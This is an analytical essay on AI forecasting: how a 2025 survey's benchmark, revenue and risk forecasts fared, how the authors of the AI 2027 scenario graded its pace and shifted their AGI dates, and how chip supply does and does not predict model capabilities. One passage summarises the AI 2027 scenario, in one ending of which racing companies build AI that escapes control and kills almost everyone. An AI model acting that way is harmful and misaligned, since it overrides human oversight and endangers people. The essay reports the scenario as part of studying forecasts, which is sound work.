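Respondents' written reasons help explain the errors. On SWE-bench Verified, they argued that the new reasoning models were well suited to coding, that companies trained their models specifically for this test, and that scores usually climb fast once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 81%, since 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model in its own tests. On Cybench, some respondents did not extrapolate from earlier scores and said the tasks looked hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so might draw scrutiny.

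Part of the Cybench error came from the survey. The organisers gave the best score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, halving the error.

### Forecasts before and after o3

The FrontierMath forecast looks less impressive when the respondents are split by date. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median happened to fall between the two, within a point of the outcome. If AI Digest had closed the survey before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been about 11% and would have had the largest error of any benchmark.

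More than half of the year's rise on FrontierMath, 22 of 39 points, therefore happened before most respondents answered. The 24% and 40.7% scores are not strictly comparable, because the first came from OpenAI's own test and the second from Epoch's, which often gives lower scores. Epoch's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

Late information also affected the ranking of individuals. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) gives the ranks of some of its staff among 413 forecasters, of whom 138 answered before o3 and 275 afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, came 8th among the early group but 41st overall, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had answered later. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, came 16th overall and 14th among the later group, so early respondents, a third of the field, took only two of the top 16 places. The early respondents may have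 differed from the others in other ways, but a few more weeks of news seems to have helped forecasters considerably.

o3 can't explain the good forecast on RE-Bench, where the best score hardly changed during the survey. The respondents expected a gain of 0.49 and the actual gain was 0.52. That outcome is itself uncertain, however. It came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. On SWE-bench Verified, the new figure may have done harm. From o3's reported 71.7%, the median forecast implied a gain of 16 points, and the actual gain was 9. Binksmith and colleagues later declined to count the 71.7% as a record because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem.

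Working more closely with a benchmark did not guarantee a better forecast of its scores. Epoch built FrontierMath, and in May 2025 its analyst expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by December. He considered even 75% reasonable, since about three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. He now thinks that he put too much weight on o3's sudden jump and that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

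### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of the dangers its models would pose without safeguards, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. The table gives the median probability that each rating would rise by at least one level during 2025.

| Area | Level at the time | Probability of a rise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | 60% | Rose |
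| Model autonomy | Low | 65% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | 30% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Without the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the average is 0.14. After OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues said in May that the weapons question would resolve as ambiguous, but it eventually resolved "yes". Epoch AI says that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard for a high rating. Many respondents had argued, apparently correctly, that models would not invent truly new threats. But a model could also earn the rating by giving enough help to someone with basic training, which they did not expect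 so soon, and biologists made a similar mistake.

Respondents made their largest error on the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

Some respondents may have forecast the whole year's revenue by mistake, but this probably wasn't the main cause. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year. Besides, anyone who multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate would have got the same answer on either reading.

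The starting figure mattered more. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated the December total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have removed two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extrapolated from rates of two to three times a year, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

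By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in late 2024 about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Epoch suspects that many respondents picked a small round number. A few went above 5%, expecting job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

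Small groups of Metaculus forecasters, with 8 to 12 people per question, made some of the same errors. They expected revenue of $16.3 billion and a SWE-bench Verified score of 89.3%. They were closer on Cybench, at 70.3%, and OSWorld, at 70.8%. However, Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers, so they may have had later information.

### Why expecting human-level AI soon did not help

Although AI progressed rapidly that year, respondents who thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030 did not score higher on the AI research benchmarks than those who gave later dates. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

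People with earlier dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. That helped them on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. On the other two benchmarks the median was nearly right, so forecasters had little to gain by departing from it.

Forecasters with long timelines can also expect high benchmark scores. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to replacing workers. Two people who disagree about that can make the same forecast for FrontierMath, and scoring that forecast won't help settle their disagreement.

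AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI help speeds people up). The survey closed on 25 January 2026, but most of its questions concern the end of the year, so it can't be scored fairly until then. Revenue should be a good test of whether forecasters overcorrect. In April 2026, in a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project noted that if existing trends continued, Anthropic would reach $100 billion and OpenAI $60 billion by the end of the year, together five times the previous year's total for all three companies. The project had no confident forecast, but found it hard to imagine Anthropic getting so far ahead of OpenAI with less compute.

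### AI 2027 and the meaning of its date

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster, wrote it with Larsen and Romeo Dean, who made the compute and security forecasts. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In AI 2027, AI mainly gets better at programming until the end of 2026 and begins to speed up AI research. During 2027 it takes over the programming at a leading company, then the rest of the research, and by the end of the year it is far better than any human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a short slowdown is enough to keep AI under control.

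Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for all this to happen, or close to it. But they gave it less than even odds of happening by then. When they published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecaster's median can be well after her most likely year because the chance of a late arrival is spread over several decades.

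A scenario is also hard to score. Each added detail makes the whole less likely to come true, and the authors included some details they considered unlikely. Lifland explains that if they had chosen the most likely development for every month, the story would never include a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though such an event has a 52% chance of happening within two years. AI 2027 gives no probability for most of what it describes, so most of it can't be given a Brier score.

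### Grading by pace

The authors instead graded the scenario by pace:

pace = progress made since the start ÷ progress predicted by the same date

A pace of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best score at the start was 72%. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace was 0.19.

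A forecast can get very different grades on the same measure, depending on the grading method. *AI 2027* also predicted an OSWorld score for August 2025, and *Checking in on AI-2027* found Claude Sonnet 4.5 three points short of it on 29 September, on a revised version of the test. Another system passed the target on 3 October. Measured by time, this is a pace of about 0.65 to 0.8, depending on whether "August" means the beginning or the end of the month. Pace also depends on the scale used, as forecast errors do. If a scenario has a quantity doubling three times in a year and it doubles only twice, the pace is 0.67 measured in doublings but 0.43 measured by the absolute increase.

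AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from February 2026, concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Results on some of the main measures varied widely:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
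| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Compute was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the size of the largest training run. The authors also judged most of their descriptions of 2025 accurate. Assistants that could book a trip or order a meal had appeared but found few regular users, while coding agents had spread quickly.

The overall figure depends on how the grades are combined. Grouping the predictions into categories such as compute, revenue and uplift gives 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. If those seven were exactly on pace on average, the other eight averaged only 53%. The authors preferred the lower, less flattering figure based on categories because their main uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve.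 This method seems right to me.

Uplift in AI research received the lowest grade, 17%. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, since the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo replied that the grade was low mainly because the authors now believe they overestimated uplift at the start. Lifland replied that the pace was 17% slower than predicted, which would make it 83% of the predicted pace.

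One set of estimates can produce both figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the authors thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast at the start and predicted 1.6 by now. They later decide that the true starting value was 1.1 and that today's is 1.35. Progress is 0.05 out of a predicted 0.3, or 17%, if measured from the old starting value, and 0.25 out of 0.3, or 83%, if measured from the revised one. Nobody observes uplift directly, so both the starting value and the current one are the authors' estimates.

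The time horizon raises a similar problem. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. But the graph the authors originally published contained an error, and the horizon grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph. Readers might reasonably use the corrected curve to judge how well the authors understood AI, but they should use the published one to check what the authors told the public in April 2025.

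### The second grading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Some of the rise reflects real events. Lifland had told readers of Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February, and that company valuations, which had been growing at 44% of the predicted pace, were now about on trend.

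But the authors had also changed what they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-bench Verified result, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. They began to grade uplift inside companies separately from uplift among the public, and left out a prediction about Chinese compute for lack of data. Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up.

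AI 2027's largest error was about public attention to AI, which was also one of the survey's largest errors. Its authors wonder whether they chose the wrong poll, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier. They may be right, but people who work on AI all day are badly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors see no sign that this has happened. Their estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months held up well, with a gap of about seven months on Epoch's index.

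Authors who grade their own forecasts make many such choices. Here they chose the measures, estimated some of the outcomes and decided which predictions to retire. They published their spreadsheets, so critics can redo the arithmetic with other choices, but an outside grader working from rules fixed in April 2025 would have been more convincing.

### From pace to dates

The AI Futures Project uses the pace of progress to adjust its longer-range forecasts. The AI 2027 scenario starts in April 2025, and its period of explosive progress spans 2027, 21 to 33 months after the start. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would fall 32 to 51 months after the start, from late 2027 to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff, the project estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

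This assumes that progress in 2025 helps predict what will happen in a later period when AI does most of the research. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of steady improvement until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap. A good grade on the steady part is evidence that its authors understand current trends, but it is little evidence about the leap, which nobody has yet been able to check.

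The authors should also have expected a pace below 1, because Lifland's median for AI that could match the best programmers was 2030, while the scenario reached that point in March 2027. Counting from April 2025, his median was about 62 months away and the scenario's date was 23 months away, which implies a pace of 37%. By this rough comparison, 65% was slower than the scenario but faster than Lifland, one of its authors, had expected.

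AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' median dates for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
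| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later and Lifland's more than three. Lifland cites corrections to the group's model, prompted partly by outside critics, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the scenario's most likely year with the new medians. Both forecasts then moved earlier, because coding agents improved faster than the authors had expected and sales of the agents rose sharply. They moved slightly earlier again in August 2026.

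A good forecaster should update on new evidence, but these dates moved by years in response to months of news. Two people who worked together with the same data also still differed by about four years. Their record on 2025 and 2026 therefore supports a forecast for next year much better than it supports either man's date for AGI.

### Close attention and shared opinions

Following AI closely clearly helped these forecasters, who knew which benchmarks companies were training for and mostly used new results within weeks. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern but underestimated Cybench scores and revenue, so they did not consistently expect too much. They were least accurate where good data were scarce or where the outcome depended on customers and voters.

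The survey can't show how much of the respondents' accuracy came from following AI closely and how much came from optimism about it. The same doubt applied to the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to follow it closely, and to answer a survey from a group that shares their view. A fair test would put the same questions, with the same starting data, to people who follow AI closely but expect little of it. The respondents with later dates are the closest to such a group, and they did just as well, which is some evidence that following AI closely mattered more than optimism.

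People who follow a field together also influence one another. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, partly, he recalls, because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found it encouraging that three methods of extrapolation, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for the automation of programming. But Kokotajlo had set one of the inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, and Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified version before choosing his own. The project discloses both facts and concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement between forecasts made this way is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

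The staff's rankings in the 2025 survey are better evidence of individual skill, because everyone answered the same questions under the same rules. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, and Larsen and Kokotajlo also finished in the top tenth. These are only the staff members who agreed to show their names, so others may have done worse. Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, kept his own ranking anonymous. Vollmer lost the most points on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected faster progress than occurred.

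## What chip supply reveals about future capabilities

Most of the compute predictions in *AI 2027* came true on schedule, while many of its predictions about benchmarks and research speed fell behind schedule. Compute seems easier to forecast. People who study the chip industry can count machines, factories and orders long before the chips are used for training, but it is much harder to work out what those chips will let a model do.

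### From chip-making machines to trained models

AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design them, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. TSMC then joins the memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging, and the finished chips go into data centres.

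The table shows how long each step takes. The times for factories and data centres come from a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. The times for wafers, memory and packaging are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Step | Lead time | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
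| EUV machines | About 70 a year now, perhaps just over 100 a year by 2030 | ASML's sales and plans |
| Chip factory | 2 to 3 years to build | Construction and equipment orders |
| Processor wafers | 10 to 16 weeks before the chip is sold | TSMC's revenue for each type of wafer |
| Memory and packaging | About 8 weeks before the sale | Memory makers' revenue, reports of packaging capacity |
| Data centre | Under a year, sometimes 8 months | Land purchases, permits, turbine orders |
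| Training run | Up to several months | Very little |

A chip factory not yet under construction will make no chips before the end of 2028. An analyst can therefore estimate the industry's maximum output for most of a three-year forecast.

Patel uses the number of EUV machines to set such a ceiling for 2030. People in the industry measure data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, takes about two million passes of a wafer through an EUV machine. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time:

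machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours a year) ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. He expects about 700 machines to exist by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

Orders can also show what a particular company is planning. In the third quarter of 2025, SemiAnalysis saw planned production of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, rise several times within six weeks. Patel thinks much of the increase was for Anthropic, which had agreed to buy TPUs before Google realised how many it would need itself. When Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Patel admits that this is a "narrative I've spun myself" from orders and data-centre deals. If he is right, someone watching the orders could have known in 2025 that Anthropic would have far more compute in 2026, but not what the next Claude model would be good at.

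Not all existing chips are in use. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that most of the finished and nearly finished chips would ship within about a quarter. But it also cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 older chips were in stock at the end of 2025, probably awaiting permission for export to China. In late 2024, buyers other than the four main chip designers took about 38% of the memory supply, which Epoch AI links to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls.

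### How fast supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published this estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips appear in Nvidia's accounts.

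These figures are for new chips. The total in use roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI was therefore taking a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. If a company starts with a tenth of the total, and its compute quadruples each year while the total triples, it will own every AI chip in the world after eight years. If the total multiplies by only 2.5 each year, this will take about five years, which is still too far off to help much in forecasting next year's models.

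The amount of available compute also depends on what it is used for. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity for ordinary AI arithmetic grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, according to Epoch AI. The speed of running a model depends heavily on how fast chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another, and newer chips have improved most at this. Patel says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips do two or three times as much raw arithmetic as its older Hopper chips, but can be about 20 times as fast at serving some Chinese models.

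The main limits on chip production in 2025 were packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that four companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they had almost nobody to outbid for packaging, so they had to wait for TSMC to add capacity.

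Memory and packaging have both remained limits. Memory was perhaps the tighter of the two in late 2025, and in July 2026 TSMC said packaging was still tight enough to hold back its customers. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, and Patel thinks ASML's machines will be in short supply by 2028 or 2029. Money could run short too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations within months.

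### Where compute stops predicting capability

Training compute was once a fairly good guide to what a model could do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the training compute of the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010, mainly because companies built larger supercomputers. Until recently, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took up 90% to 99% of a language model's training compute. More pre-training reliably produced better models. OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT.

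To forecast capabilities from chip supply, an analyst has to know how much of a company's compute goes into training, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training or running the models it released.

Serving users can require a very large number of chips. In early 2026 Anthropic had about 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of compute. Patel estimated that if its annualized revenue kept rising by $6 billion a month, after ten months it would have to spend about $40 billion a year more on compute to serve the extra customers. At $10 billion per gigawatt, that is four more gigawatts. Anthropic's total compute could therefore nearly triple without any increase in its spending on training.

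Training methods also change. Reasoning training, the trial-and-error stage after pre-training, has produced large gains from little compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would hardly have changed the score.

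A model's training total doesn't include all the compute that contributes to its abilities. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, so much of its ability comes from compute the developer used to train the larger model. Search and programming tools can also improve a finished model's results without further training.

More training compute does not always produce a more capable model. OpenAI released both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. But it very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch's rough explanation is that reasoning training let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. For example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further, the new methods would have produced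 an equally good model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of further training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more time, experiments and training data while competitors were catching up or ahead. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who inferred from this growth that GPT-5 would involve a much larger training run would have been wrong.

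Epoch expected the older pattern to return, with GPT-6 probably using more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but outsiders can't check the forecast without an estimate of the models' training compute. Costa's audit found no such estimate for any closed system released in the first eight months of 2026.

### What perfect knowledge of chips would be worth

Researchers often combine compute and better methods into one quantity, effective compute. It is the amount of compute that a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with the old methods:

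effective compute = growth in training compute × gain in efficiency

Suppose an analyst knows that a company will triple its training compute next year, but efficiency could improve anywhere from 2-fold to 10-fold. Effective compute will then rise between 6-fold and 30-fold, and better information about chips can't narrow that range.

To see how much the chip information was worth, suppose that without it the analyst would have expected training compute to grow between 2-fold and 4.5-fold. All these numbers are invented. Treat each range as an 80% interval, with the two quantities independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale:

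| What the forecaster knows | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2× to 4.5× | 2× to 10× | 5.4× to 33× |
| Exact training compute | 3× | 2× to 10× | 6× to 30× |
| Exact efficiency gain | 2× to 4.5× | 4.5× | 9× to 20× |

The first range is narrower than 4× to 45× because training compute and the efficiency gain are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. Knowing training compute exactly improves the forecast only slightly, while knowing the efficiency gain helps much more because it was more uncertain. The result would reverse if efficiency improved at a steady, well-known rate and compute were hard to predict. Even then, the forecaster would have to convert effective compute into a benchmark score or a time horizon, which adds uncertainty.

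Knowledge of chip supply is more useful for comparing developers. If two companies adopt the same methods at about the same time, the efficiency gain multiplies their compute equally, so a company with five times its rival's training compute also has five times the effective compute. But companies do not always have the same methods, as the reportedly weaker performance of GPT-4.5 against a smaller Claude model suggests.

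### How well people forecast chips

The example assumed perfect knowledge of chips, which nobody has. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the coming year and later grades them itself. It scored 57% on its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting partly correct predictions as half. A breakdown of the predictions up to 2024 gives 44% for hardware and 75% for industry, which covers adoption, products and what companies do.

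This is weak evidence that chips are harder to forecast. The hardware score comes from eight predictions (three right, one partly right and four wrong) and the industry score from ten. If both kinds had the same hit rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in fully correct predictions about a third of the time. The failures also included mergers between chip companies that never closed and a stock-market value that ASML took years longer than predicted to approach, and a forecaster could get these wrong but still correctly predict how many chips TSMC will make.

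The forecasters say their misses were more about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Being three years early is a serious error in a near-term forecast.

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a more detailed review from the research firm Creative Strategies, found that most of the chip forecasts it examined, from the firm and others, had been too low. Many of its comparisons set an old forecast against a newer one, which shows only that analysts changed their minds. The clearest comparisons with what happened include one for packaging, where the result is Epoch AI's estimate.

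| Quantity | When forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chip sales, 2024 | January 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion |
| All chip sales, 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion |
| Memory sales, 2024 | Late 2023 | About $130 billion | $165 billion |
| Packaging capacity, 2025 | August 2023 | 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month | 65,000 to 75,000 by year-end |

The forecasts for total chip sales were quite accurate, but the totals didn't show a large change in what customers were buying. The packaging forecast mattered much more for AI, and it was too low by a factor of two to three. It also gave little chance that packaging would remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. Capacity grew far faster than forecast, but demand grew even faster. Analysts then overcorrected slightly. In January 2025 they expected TSMC to exceed 80,000 wafers a month by the end of the year,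 which is above Epoch's estimate.

Bajarin thinks analysts mostly planned for the chips needed to train models and underestimated how many would be needed to run them. They also underestimated prices. His own forecasts stayed too low even after these errors were visible. In an article looking ahead to 2026, he expected worldwide chip revenue to pass $1 trillion by the end of the decade. By July 2026, his model projected revenue of $1.79 trillion for that year.

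Patel has erred in the other direction. In 2024 he expected the biggest cluster of AI chips to equal a million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre was equivalent to 300,000 H100s in June 2025 and has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. That trend gives roughly half a million by the end of 2025, about half of Patel's forecast. However, he was willing to count several connected sites as one cluster and called his own definition "wishy-washy", so the forecast might have come true on a looser reading.

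Bajarin's chip forecasts were too low, but raising every chip forecast for that reason would be a mistake, because Metaculus forecasters overestimated growth in compute before 2023.

Part of the difficulty is that chipmakers themselves know little about demand. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, says chip executives' real view of demand is "precisely zero". He explains that chipmakers are far from end users, and that customers hoard chips and place duplicate orders during a shortage. If a company needs 100,000 chips and orders that many from each of two suppliers, the suppliers see demand for 200,000, and half of it vanishes when deliveries speed up.

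Suppliers remember earlier booms that ended in cancelled orders, so they tend to discount real demand as well. Patel says AI companies ask for a certain amount of compute, Nvidia plans for a little less, and some firms further down the supply chain plan for half. Orders can overstate demand even while the industry is building too little. The analyst has to judge both errors, because counting orders more carefully won't correct either.

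### What a chip analyst can rule out

Knowing the chip supply is most useful for ruling things out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took three months at Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger. A forecaster can be confident that nobody will complete such a run there next year. Huawei's customers could still train a good model by finding more efficient methods or distilling another developer's model.

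Hardware also changes slowly enough to help forecasters estimate when new capabilities will arrive. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. Many of the chips that will train models in 2028 are therefore already on sale or in production.

Physical limits are less certain further into the future because companies find ways around them. When the electricity grid couldn't supply enough power, data-centre builders installed their own gas turbines. Patel concedes that if EUV machines became scarce enough, companies might make AI chips in older factories that don't need them, although those chips would be much less efficient. His ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year also leaves out improvements in EUV machines.

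### Chip analysts' forecasts about models

Chip analysts sometimes go further and predict which models will be best. In August 2023, *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold by the end of the year. Its headline said Google's coming model, Gemini, "Smashes GPT-4 By 5X". The forecast is specific enough to check, but it concerns compute, so it could come true without Gemini being the better model. Business Insider's *AI bros are at war* (2023) took the post to mean that Google would win at AI because it had the most top chips.

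Three years later, Patel's firm had a much lower opinion of Google's AI research. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) described a "long term failure" at Google DeepMind while Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year. Google had the chips but sold a great deal of compute to others, including Anthropic. This is one firm's judgement of DeepMind, but it counts against the idea that the company with the most chips will have the best models.

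In his 2024 interview, Patel made a forecast that was more directly about capability. He had "tremendous belief" in GPT-5 and expected it to astonish people. He reasoned that GPT-4o was very good for its small size, so a large model built with the same methods should be far better. Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry and took part in the interview, was doubtful. He said investors' plans depended on GPT-5 being impressive, and that nobody had seen it yet.

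How much GPT-5 improved depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Epoch AI found dramatic gains on benchmarks between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But OpenAI had released several models in between, and Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that the consensus among testers he trusted was that the new model was an incremental improvement. Patel's forecast was more accurate than his reasoning. OpenAI did train a very large model, GPT-4.5, but then got better results from a smaller one. Jon Y better predicted how people would receive GPT-5, but investment continued anyway. In March 2026, four of the largest technology companies were planning to spend about $600 billion in a year, mostly on AI.

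In the March 2026 interview, Patel also forecast that the gap between American and Chinese models would widen, because American companies were adding compute much faster and had begun to hide their models' reasoning, which Chinese developers could learn from. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best model with freely downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. One estimate can't show whether the gap is widening, and Patel didn't give a date or a measure for judging his forecast.

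In February 2026, SemiAnalysis reported in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) that Anthropic's coding agent was writing 4% of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. SemiAnalysis predicted that the agent would write more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of the year.

The closest available check is Amplifying (2026), which sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests (proposed changes) at the start of December. About 17.8% showed signs of an AI agent. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the public agent activity that Amplifying can attribute, so its share of pull requests may be near 15%. SemiAnalysis forecast its share of commits, not pull requests, and agents can leave no visible trace, so the true figure could be higher. Unless it is, the forecast was too high, but still much closer than assuming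 the share would stay at 4%.

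## What people inside frontier labs know and what they predict

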